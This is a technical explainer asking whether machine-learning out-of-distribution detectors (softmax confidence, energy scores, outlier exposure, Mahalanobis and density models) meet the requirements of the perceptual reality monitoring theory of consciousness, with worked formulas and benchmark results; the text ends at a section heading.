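# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detectors as candidate reality monitors

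## What is perceptual reality monitoring, and why might an anomaly detector count as one?

Perceptual reality monitoring is the task of telling whether a perceptual state reflects the world at this moment or has some other origin, such as imagination, memory or random activity in the nervous system. Perceptual reality monitoring theory, developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, holds roughly that a perceptual state is conscious when a mechanism in the brain marks it as a reliable guide to the world. Engineers attach anomaly detectors to machine-learning systems to score how familiar or typical an input is, or how confidently the system handles it, so that the system can set aside inputs it would probably get wrong. Such a detector seems much like the mechanism in Lau's theory, because it grades incoming material and can keep some of it from going further. One can check whether a detector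 meets the theory's requirements without first deciding whether the theory is true.

The specification relies on a distinction between first-order representations, which represent something in the world, and metarepresentations, or higher-order representations, which represent something about another representation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023), a report by nineteen philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, illustrates this with a red apple. A visual representation of the apple is first-order, and a belief that one has such a representation is higher-order. Lau's theory is one of several "higher-order theories". The usual argument for these theories is that if a mental state is conscious, whoever is in it is aware of being in it, and being aware of something requires representing it, so a conscious state requires a representation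 of that state. Butlin and colleagues point out that the argument needs "aware" to have the same sense in both premises, weak enough that every conscious state involves awareness of it and strong enough that awareness requires representation.

### Why perception needs a monitor

Neurons that normally signal some feature of the world also fire when that feature is absent. In *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, the philosopher Michel gives examples caused by noise, memory and expectation. Because of noise, cells that respond to faces sometimes fire spontaneously, at rates just as high as a real face would produce. When someone studies five objects and then holds them in mind for ten seconds with nothing to look at, researchers can still decode the objects' identities and locations from activity in visual areas, though Michel concedes that the brain may recode remembered objects in a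 different format. The brain can also activate the representation of an expected stimulus before the stimulus arrives.

In each case, believing what the neurons signal would be a mistake. For example, someone who expects a dog should not conclude from this that there is one in the room. Michel infers that similar signals must sometimes affect belief differently, and that some mechanism between perception and thought must determine which effect each signal has.

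Imagination makes it harder to tell which experiences come from the outside world. *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) reviews studies in which working memory, mental imagery, dreaming and hallucination all engage much of the machinery of ordinary seeing. In a hallucination or a dream, the person takes an internally generated experience for a real one. The reverse happens in the Perky effect, described by Mary Cheves West Perky in 1910, in which people imagining an object mistake a faint picture of it on the screen in front of them for their own imagery. The effect disappears once the picture is clearly above the threshold of visibility. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) gave each participant a single trial, because people quickly learn that real stimuli are being shown. They found that imagined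 and perceived signals mix, and that people judge whether the mixed signal is real by its strength.

### How the discriminator works

Michel calls the sorting mechanism the discriminator, a name that comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces synthetic data and another learns to tell them from real data. (Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, set out the comparison with the brain. Older psychology writes of "reality testing" in perception and keeps "reality monitoring" for memories.)

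The discriminator receives only some neural signals. Signals that are too weak or too brief never reach it, and others, such as the output of retinal ganglion cells, have no route to it. The signals that do reach it have either external or internal causes. The internally caused ones are either noise or top-down activity of the sort that memory and expectation produce. The discriminator's main function is to stop internally generated signals from having the effects on belief and behaviour that only externally caused signals should have.

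To do this it needs cues. The most important, Michel suggests, is the signal-to-noise ratio, by which he means how far current sensory activity departs from the average level of noise. He gives no formula, but signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of perceptual decisions, offers a simple one. Let *a* be the current activity of a group of neurons, μ the average activity of the same group when there is nothing to perceive, and σ the typical size of the fluctuations around that average. Then the quantity of interest is

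$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A large *z* means that noise alone would rarely produce such activity. The raw value of *a* would be a poor guide because it varies with the state of the nervous system as well as with the stimulus. But *z* is only as reliable as the values of μ and σ used to calculate it. The discriminator must either track the noise or make assumptions about it, and Michel thinks assumptions are more plausible. Wrong assumptions lead to wrong classifications, which is how he explains blindsight, the ability of some brain-damaged patients to respond to things they report not seeing.

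Other cues are useful but unreliable. A signal that changes with one's intentions is probably self-generated, but people also control much of what they really perceive by moving their eyes. Predictability is even harder to use as a cue. Michel holds that involuntary internal signals are usually less predictable than external ones. Dijkstra and colleagues note that deliberate imagery should be more predictable than perception, while imagery that fits badly with the brain's model of its surroundings should be less predictable. Strength is also an imperfect cue, because people with extremely vivid imagery still experience it as imagined. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that no single factor unambiguously marks an experience as internal or external, and they propose that higher-level circuits weigh several factors together.

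Researchers disagree about how elaborate this evaluation needs to be. The preprint *Perceptual reality monitoring as higher-order inference on sensory precision* models reality judgements as evaluations of how precise a sensory signal is, and its simulations reproduce a wide range of findings on imagery and expectation from that one mechanism. A conference abstract by a group that includes Dijkstra, Morales and Peters contrasts Lau's theory, which posits a dedicated monitoring signal, with a closely related rival, higher-order state space theory, in which the main cue is the vividness of the representation itself. If the latter is right, the human monitor may be simpler than Michel's account suggests, and a machine would have less to imitate.

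The most distinctive part of Michel's account is the discriminator's output, which he proposes is a pointer together with a verdict. In computing, a pointer is a symbol that refers to a location in memory. If address 100 holds today's date, a pointer to address 100 refers to the date without containing it, and a program can follow the pointer to read the date. Suppose the activity representing a red dot sits at "address" 101 in the visual system. The discriminator's output is then, in effect, either "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated". This output is a metarepresentation because it is about a state of the perceiver. It is also very compact because it doesn't repeat the detail about the dot's redness and position, which stays at 101.

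Finally, when the system that forms beliefs receives a pointer with a favourable verdict, it follows the pointer, finds the red dot, and acquires a strong disposition to believe that it is seeing one. This disposition persists even in someone who has been reliably told that there is no dot, much as the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to people who have measured them. Michel imagines a robot with colour sensors and this architecture, which might report that it knows there is nothing red nearby but still feels the urge to believe that there is. Signals that the discriminator misses or classes as unreliable produce no such urge.

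On this theory, a person consciously perceives the red dot when the discriminator monitors the state that represents the dot and sends the belief system a pointer to that state. If a fault keeps the state from activating the discriminator, the person may still represent the dot, and the representation may still affect behaviour, but the person is unaware of seeing anything and isn't inclined to believe there is a dot. Michel counts this as unconscious seeing. He adds that the theory is incomplete because it addresses why only some states are conscious, but not why red looks the way it does.

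### From the theory to five requirements

Butlin and colleagues turned this theory and several rivals into "indicator properties", features that would make an AI system a better candidate for consciousness. Their working assumption was that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers dispute. Michel is one of the nineteen authors, so their version of the theory is not an independent check on his. Three of their indicators concern the monitor.

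HOT-1 calls for "generative, top-down or noisy perception modules", because a monitor discriminates between sources of perceptual activity and would have nothing to distinguish if that activity had only one possible source. HOT-2, the central condition, calls for "metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise". HOT-3 calls for an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, and with a strong disposition to update its beliefs in line with the monitor's output. Butlin and colleagues give a further reason for HOT-3, which is that a label means "real" because the system as a whole tends to take the labelled contents as real when it acts. On this view, a detector's score would not be a judgment about reality if nothing in the system relied on it, however the score was produced.

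A fourth indicator, HOT-4, concerns the qualities of experience and is not relevant to the monitor. The successor paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the general method of using indicators from neuroscientific theories to inform one's credence that a particular system is conscious.

Michel's account and the indicators together yield five requirements for a reality monitor:

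1. Several sources of internal activity. The system's perceptual states can come about in more than one way, for example from a stimulus, from noise or from a stored trace.
2. A judgement directed at internal states. The monitor assesses a state of the system, as opposed to the object in front of the camera.
3. Sensitivity to the reliability of those states. The verdict varies with how well the state reflects the world now.
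4. An output that refers to the state judged. Other parts of the system can tell which state the verdict concerns.
5. A strong influence on belief and action. The verdict changes what the system takes to be true and what it does, and the rest of the system cannot easily overrule it.

The list is this reference's own arrangement and appears in neither source. It splits HOT-2 into two requirements because a device can meet one without the other. A gauge of a vision system's memory use is directed at an internal state, but its reading has nothing to do with reliability. A fog sensor on a car's roof predicts quite well when the vision system will make mistakes, without examining the system itself.

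The fourth requirement is the most open to dispute because it comes from Michel's pointer, and the indicators do not mention pointers. A detector that failed only this requirement would not satisfy Michel's version of the theory but might still satisfy the looser one. The third requirement is also difficult, because the sources sometimes distinguish reliable states from unreliable ones and sometimes external causes from internal ones. These distinctions usually coincide, but not when a real stimulus produces a badly distorted representation, or when someone vividly expects a dog and a dog happens to be there. The third requirement is stated in terms of reliability because the indicator is.

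### What an anomaly detector measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs into ten kinds of animal. If it is a neural network, it passes the pixels through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The values in the intermediate layers are called hidden features. They encode whatever proved useful during training, such as textures and shapes, and are the obvious place to look for first-order representations. The final layer produces one number for each class, called a logit, and the classifier chooses the class with the largest logit. One logit is always the largest, so the classifier will name an animal even for a photograph of a teapot.

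Engineers want detectors because a classifier may be given a picture of something it was not trained to recognize, such as a teapot. The training photographs came from some distribution, meaning a source that yields certain kinds of picture with certain frequencies. Further pictures from the same source are in-distribution, and pictures from any other source are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The teapot is a case of semantic shift, because it belongs to a class that was not in the training data and every label the classifier can give is wrong. A pencil sketch of a dog is a case of covariate shift, where the appearance has changed but the correct label is still "dog", and the classifier may well be right. This difference matters for reliability because an unusual input does not necessarily lead to an unreliable answer.

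A detector computes an anomaly score, a single number for each input, and compares it with a threshold. Some methods give high scores to familiar inputs and others to strange ones, but this is only a difference of sign. If high means familiar, the detector passes inputs that score above the threshold and flags the rest. Raising the threshold catches more teapots but also flags more animals.

Researchers usually summarise this trade-off with two figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input:

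$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With a thousand pictures of each kind, 950 in-distribution pictures pass, and if 300 OOD pictures also pass, the FPR@95 is 30%. In this use, both figures measure how well the score separates two sources of pictures, so a detector could reach an AUROC of 1 without anyone checking whether the classifier had named any of the animals correctly.

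### The case for calling a detector a monitor

The best reason to take the comparison seriously is that Butlin and colleagues' sketch of a reality monitor built with standard methods has much the same structure as a detector. In their design, a first network produces perceptual representations across its layers. Other networks each take the activity of one layer as input and output the probability that the representation in that layer is veridical. A threshold, sharp or gradual, turns this probability into a "real" tag. The networks that reason and act receive perceptual representations only to the extent that they carry the tag. Butlin and colleagues observe that this would reproduce the stubbornness of conscious perception, since no amount of reasoning in these networks could alter the tag.

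Many anomaly detectors also take a network's hidden features or logits, reduce them to one number and apply a threshold. Engineers can use the result as a gate in a larger system, so that a vehicle's planning software, for example, never receives an object label that the detector has flagged. The motive resembles Michel's. Just as neurons fire for all sorts of reasons, a classifier gives an answer for every input, and any system that depends on those answers needs protection from the bad ones.

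Many anomaly scores, like the discriminator's main cue, measure distance from a baseline. For the discriminator, activity far from a noise baseline counts as trustworthy, whereas for the detector, an input far from the training data counts as suspect. The two could disagree if a car's camera failed while the hidden features from the last clear frame, an empty road, remained in a buffer. A detector that scores typicality would pass those features because they are typical of the training data, but a reality monitor should not, because they no longer reflect the current state of the road.

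Evidence from people gives some reason for caution about treating a classifier's confidence score as a judgment about reality, though such a score might seem closer to what the theory requires than a measure of how typical the input is. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) used a detection task in which participants sometimes mistake their own imagery for a real stimulus, and also asked them how confident they were. The ratings did not distinguish imagery from real stimuli, so a high confidence score in a machine is not necessarily a judgment that its input is real either.

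An anomaly detector can therefore be a stronger or weaker candidate for a reality monitor, depending first on its input. A detector that works directly on pixels, with no access to the classifier, resembles the fog sensor on the roof, while one that uses the classifier's hidden features or logits at least computes its score from the states that a reality monitor would have to evaluate.

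## How do softmax confidence and the energy score work?

Maximum softmax probability and the energy score are the two simplest scores engineers compute from a classifier's internal states. Both need only the logits, so engineers can add either one to an existing classifier without retraining it.

### From hidden features to probabilities

Let *h*(*x*) be the list of hidden features in the last layer before the output, for an input *x*. In a typical classifier, the final layer stores a list of weights *w<sub>k</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>k</sub>* for each class *k*, and computes the logit

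$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

The logit is large when the hidden features match the pattern of weights for that class. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the classifier converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. The function that does this is the softmax:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and horses produces the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the probability of "dog" is 54.6/58.3, or 0.936. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each picture is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label.

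### Maximum softmax probability

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these probabilities, 0.936 in the example. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* as a baseline for predicting whether a classifier has mislabelled an input and whether the input comes from a different distribution. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets and only 0.61 for words from weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper prose.

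Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading softmax confidence as the probability that the classifier is right. The exponential function magnifies small differences between logits, and their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, and most digits scored even higher than the noise, so the score still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90.

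Softmax confidence measures how strongly a classifier favors one known label over the others. A classifier trained on animals may give a low score to a teapot that resembles none of them, but it may also give a low score to an ordinary photograph of an animal that could be a dog or a wolf.

Engineers can adjust the score with a temperature *T*, dividing every logit by *T* before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities. At *T* = 10, the top probability for the logits (4, 1, 0) falls from 0.936 to 0.415. For calibration, engineers choose *T* so that the probabilities match how often the classifier is right. Temperature is useful for detection because it can change how inputs rank. The logits (5, 2.5, −5) give a top probability of 0.924 at *T* = 1, slightly below the 0.936 of (4, 1, 0), but at *T* = 10 they give 0.466, well above 0.415. The score depends mostly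 on the gap between the top two logits when the temperature is low, and on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits when it is very high.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used this in a detector called ODIN. ODIN also slightly changes the input's pixels, using the gradient of the network's output. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) explains that this change should affect familiar inputs more than unfamiliar ones and so widen the gap between their scores.

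### The energy score

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, and no choice of temperature can recover it. Adding 4 to each logit in the example gives (8, 5, 4). Every exponential becomes 54.6 times larger, but so does their sum, so the probabilities stay the same.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

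At *T* = 1, the energy is minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The name comes from free energy in statistical physics. Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input, so Liu and colleagues use −*E*(*x*) as the score and flag inputs whose score falls below a threshold.

A short derivation relates the energy to the maximum softmax probability. Write *f*<sub>max</sub> for the largest logit. Then, for *T* = 1,

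$$\log \max_k p(k \mid x) = \log \frac{e^{f_{\max}(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = f_{\max}(x) - \log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)} = f_{\max}(x) + E(x)$$

The logarithm of the softmax score is therefore the top logit plus the energy. If all the logits rise by 4, the top logit rises by 4 and the energy falls by 4, so their sum doesn't change.

| Logits | Top softmax probability | Energy (*T* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | −4.07 |
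| (8, 5, 4) | 0.936 | −8.07 |
| (2.97, 2.97, 2.97) | 0.333 | −4.07 |

The last row shows that energy has the opposite blind spot. A three-way tie has the same energy as a clear win for "dog", because energy measures the total logit evidence, whichever classes it favours.

Liu and colleagues argue that the softmax score loses useful information. Its logarithm is the sum of the top logit and the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so adding the two partly cancels the difference useful for detection. In their example, a CIFAR-10 picture and an out-of-distribution picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

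Rival classes also affect the two scores in opposite ways. If the logit for "wolf" rises while "dog" still has the highest logit, the softmax score goes down but the negative energy goes up. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares both scores with the top logit alone, which ignores the rivals, on three networks. The softmax score had the lowest FPR@95 on one network, energy on another and the top logit on the third. Whether strong rivals indicate an out-of-distribution input seems to depend on the network.

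Softmax confidence resembles Michel's signal-to-noise cue, which measures activity against a baseline. The softmax compares the logits with one another, so any background level common to all of them cancels. The energy score keeps that background, which helps if the background is informative about the input and does harm if it isn't.

In the original experiments, Liu and colleagues reported that using energy instead of softmax confidence reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR@95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets. Raising the temperature made energy a worse detector, so they recommended leaving *T* at 1. Detection likely worsens because, at high temperatures, energy ranks inputs by the average of their logits, which is a poor indicator of whether any class fits.

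### Does energy track how common an input is?

The theoretical case for energy is that it follows the probability density of the inputs, meaning how likely the source of the training data is to produce pictures like this one. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) writes out the argument. One can use the logits to define a joint probability for inputs and labels, in which the probability of *x* with label *k* is proportional to the exponential of the logit. Summing over the labels gives, at *T* = 1,

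$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}{Z} = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad -\log p(x) = E(x) + \log Z$$

Here *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it for images, but it is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect how inputs rank by density. The input with the lowest energy has the highest density.

The algebra is correct, but the logits define this density, and nothing so far makes it resemble the density of the training data. The construction comes from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). In it, Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues noted that shifting all the logits for an input by the same amount changes the input's density without affecting the classifier. They called this an extra degree of freedom and trained it separately.

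The shift can be a different number for each input. Let *c*(*x*) be any function at all, and add it to every logit:

$$f_k'(x) = f_k(x) + c(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p'(k \mid x) = p(k \mid x), \qquad E'(x) = E(x) - c(x)$$

The probabilities and the cross-entropy loss are unchanged for every input, but the energies can now be anything. Two classifiers could give every picture the same probabilities yet rank the pictures in opposite orders of energy. Ordinary training therefore does not determine the energy.

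Liu and colleagues argue that familiar data should have low energy because training pushes up the logit of the correct class. This usually happens, but the loss doesn't require it. Suppose the three logits start at (0, 0, 0), with an energy of −1.10, and the correct label is "dog". Moving them to (2, −1, −1) raises the probability of "dog" to 0.909 and lowers the energy to −2.09. Moving them to (0, −3, −3) instead produces the same probability and the same loss, but raises the energy to −0.09.

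Standard training tends towards the former. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits always sums to zero, so an update made directly to the logits would raise the correct one and lower the others by the same total amount. In a real network, the updates go through shared weights, so these changes may not balance exactly. Low energy on the training data is therefore mostly a side effect of the optimiser, and the loss doesn't constrain the energy of pictures outside the training set.

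The energy score can also include offsets unrelated to the input. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) points out that some classes receive systematically larger logits than others, even when the evidence for them is no stronger. Its detector subtracts each class's average logit, measured on familiar data, before computing the energy. This removes fixed differences between classes but not shifts that vary from one input to the next.

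### Training with outliers

Developers can settle the matter by changing the training. In outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, the classifier also trains on a large collection of unrelated pictures. The aim for these is a uniform output, with equal probability for every class. If *K* is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the new term, the loss is

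$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p(k \mid x)\right]$$

The detector still uses the maximum softmax probability. Its average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10, with outliers scraped from the web, and from 0.649 to 0.922 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The test outliers came from different sources than the training ones. For example, a classifier for house numbers learned to flag emojis after exposure to natural photographs. Variety in the training outliers appears to matter. A network trained with noise-distorted images as outliers memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and got no better at detecting other outliers.

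Energy fine-tuning, from Liu and colleagues, uses outliers to shape the energy instead. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\right]$$

The penalty applies to familiar pictures with energy above *m*<sub>in</sub> and to outliers with energy below *m*<sub>out</sub>, where *m*<sub>in</sub> is the lower of the two. (The ranges printed in the 2020 paper appear to have the two thresholds swapped. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, sets both from its own classifier's energies.) On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty lowered the average FPR@95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

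Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal classifier would learn from each method. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that *x* came from the familiar data and not from the outlier collection, and let *m*(*x*) be the top probability that an ideal ordinary classifier would give. After outlier exposure, the top probability becomes

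$$q(x)\,m(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

With three classes, a picture that would ordinarily score 0.936 scores 0.635 if it is equally likely to have come from either collection. The score now depends on both how strongly the classifier favors one label and how familiar the picture is.

After energy fine-tuning, the ideal energy is a weighted average of the two margins:

$$E(x) = q(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1 - q(x))\,m_{\text{out}}$$

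With margins of −23 and −5, the same half-and-half picture would have an energy of −14. The class probabilities remain those of an ordinary classifier, because the method changes only what the cross-entropy loss leaves free. Energy now has a definite meaning, but only as the output of a binary discriminator between two collections of pictures. Michel's discriminator also sorts by origin, but it sorts signals inside the perceiver by whether their cause is external or internal. Here both collections come from outside the network, and the training includes no hidden state that arose without a picture.

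### How the scores compare on newer benchmarks

The energy score's early advantage has mostly shrunk. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested about forty methods under the same rules. It reports separate results for near-OOD images, which are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and far-OOD images, which are easier. The figures below are AUROCs for classifiers trained without outliers. ImageNet-1K is a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it.

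| Familiar data | Near: softmax | Near: energy | Far: softmax | Far: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.876 | 0.907 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.852 | 0.895 |

The energy score is ahead on far-OOD images in every row, but by a large margin only on ImageNet-1K. On near-OOD images, the softmax score is slightly ahead in three of the four rows. The CIFAR-10 gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. Temperature scaling slightly improved the softmax score in every column, to 0.771 and 0.876 on ImageNet-1K.

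Outlier exposure did better on near-OOD images, scoring 0.948 on CIFAR-10 and 0.883 on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues found that it helps mainly when the test outliers resemble the training ones. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure was slightly worse than the plain softmax score for far-OOD images. They didn't test it on ImageNet-1K because suitable outliers were too hard to find.

Neither score is consistently better on newer classifiers, either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an average FPR@95 of 66.5% for the softmax score over many models and test sets, and over 60% for energy. On its ImageNet-based test, both scores had an FPR@95 of about 77% with ResNet-50, an older network, but with a large DINOv2 model, energy had 47% and softmax 56%.

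Energy can also do much worse than the softmax score. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tests zero-shot models, which classify a picture by matching it to written class names and need no training on those particular classes. With ImageNet-1K as the familiar data, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.794 and energy had 0.370. A figure that far below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar pictures usually had *more* total logit evidence than the familiar ones. With handwritten digits as the familiar data, energy did better, at 0.993 against 0.855 for softmax. This inconsistency is roughly what one would expect, because ordinary training doesn't constrain the level of the logits. An engineer therefore has to test on each model whether a higher level indicates familiarity.

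## How do Mahalanobis and density-based detectors work?

Ordinary training barely constrains the overall level of the logits, so the energy score doesn't reliably measure how typical an input is. Mahalanobis and density-based detectors measure typicality more directly, by fitting a probability distribution to the training data and scoring new inputs against it. The Mahalanobis detector fits its distribution to a classifier's hidden features, while most density-based detectors fit theirs to the pictures themselves.

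### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a trained classifier and leave it unchanged. They run the training pictures through it and record the hidden features *h*(*x*) in the last layer before the output. They then compute the mean μ<sub>c</sub> of the features for each class *c*, and a single covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together:

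$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} h(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} (h(x_i) - \mu_c)(h(x_i) - \mu_c)^\top$$

Here *N*<sub>c</sub> is the number of training pictures in class *c*, and *N* is the total. For a new input, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keeps the smallest:

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\; (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

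The score is −*D*², so a high score means a familiar input.

Suppose a classifier has only two hidden features, which vary independently with variances 4 and 0.25, and one class has its mean at (0, 0). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at ordinary distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, so the first point is an unremarkable one standard deviation from the mean, while the second is four.

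When the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of ((*a* − μ)/σ)² over all features. The term (*a* − μ)/σ is the formula for the signal-to-noise cue, applied to each feature with the activity that a known class usually produces as the baseline.

### What the softmax leaves out

Lee and colleagues use hidden features because softmax confidence can be high even for inputs that lie far from the training data. Their Gaussian model makes it easy to see why. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ<sub>c</sub> and covariance Σ, the log density for class *c* is, up to a constant,

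$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c) = -\tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \;+\; \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

The last two terms together have the form of a logit, *w<sub>c</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>c</sub>*. The first term shifts all the logits equally, so the softmax cancels it and ordinary training does not constrain it. This term carries much of the information about how far out the features lie, and the Mahalanobis detector estimates it from the training features.

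An input can have high softmax confidence even when it is far from every class mean. For example, suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 and two classes have means at −1 and 1. An input at *h* = 1, exactly at the mean of the second class, has a softmax confidence of 0.881. An input at *h* = 10 has a softmax confidence above 0.99999999, but its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean is 81.

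This argument assumes that the features are Gaussian, but a softmax classifier's features need not be. To support the assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each test picture to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and got about the same accuracy as with the softmax. So the means and the covariance contain most of the information the network uses to tell the known classes apart. This result is weaker evidence about how the features are distributed far from the means, where a detector has to work.

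Lee and colleagues also slightly changed the input's pixels to raise the score, as in ODIN. They repeated the whole procedure at several layers and added up the scores, with weights from a logistic regression fitted to validation samples. Earlier layers often separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures better than the last one. The results below are for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar data.

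| Detector | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 68% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.939 | 45% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer, changed input | 0.983 | 8% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.984 | 9% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers, changed input | 0.991 | 4% |

The plain distance did better than the softmax score but worse than ODIN, so much of the method's advantage came from the refinements.

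The multi-layer version is fairly close to the reality monitor that Butlin and colleagues sketch, but its regression is trained to separate normal samples from abnormal ones, rather than veridical representations from non-veridical ones. Because the layers' scores are added, the result also doesn't show which layer was unusual.

### Two variants

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the class minus a second distance, which is computed from the mean and covariance of all the training features, ignoring class. In the two-feature example, suppose that the classes differ only in the first feature and that the class at (0, 0) is at the overall mean. Over the whole training set, the variance of the first feature might then be 20, while the variance of the second stays at 0.25. For the point (0, 2), both distances are 16, so the relative distance is 0. For the point (2, 0), the relative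 distance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The aim is to discount features that don't help tell the classes apart, but the detector will then miss an unfamiliar object that stands out only in such a feature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* points out that methods of this kind can use only the covariances of familiar data, which don't show which features will matter for unfamiliar data.

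Nearest-neighbour detectors drop the Gaussian assumption. They store the features of the training pictures and score a new input by its distance to, for example, the tenth-closest stored example. The features of a class can then form a cluster of any shape, but the detector has to keep the training features and search through them for each new input.

### Density models of the input

A density-based detector uses a generative model to learn how the training pictures are distributed, then flags inputs that have a low probability density *p*(*x*) under that model. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994 as a check on neural networks. The reasoning is that a classifier has probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to be reliable there.

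Several kinds of generative model can supply the density, or something close to it. A normalizing flow is an invertible function *f* that turns a picture into a code *z* = *f*(*x*) of the same size, trained so that the codes of familiar pictures follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. It gives an exact value:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

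The first term is the density of the code. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much the function stretches or compresses space around *x*. A variational autoencoder compresses a picture into a code and reconstructs it from that code. Its density is only approximate. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and a detector can use the model's training error on a new picture as a score.

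### The likelihood paradox

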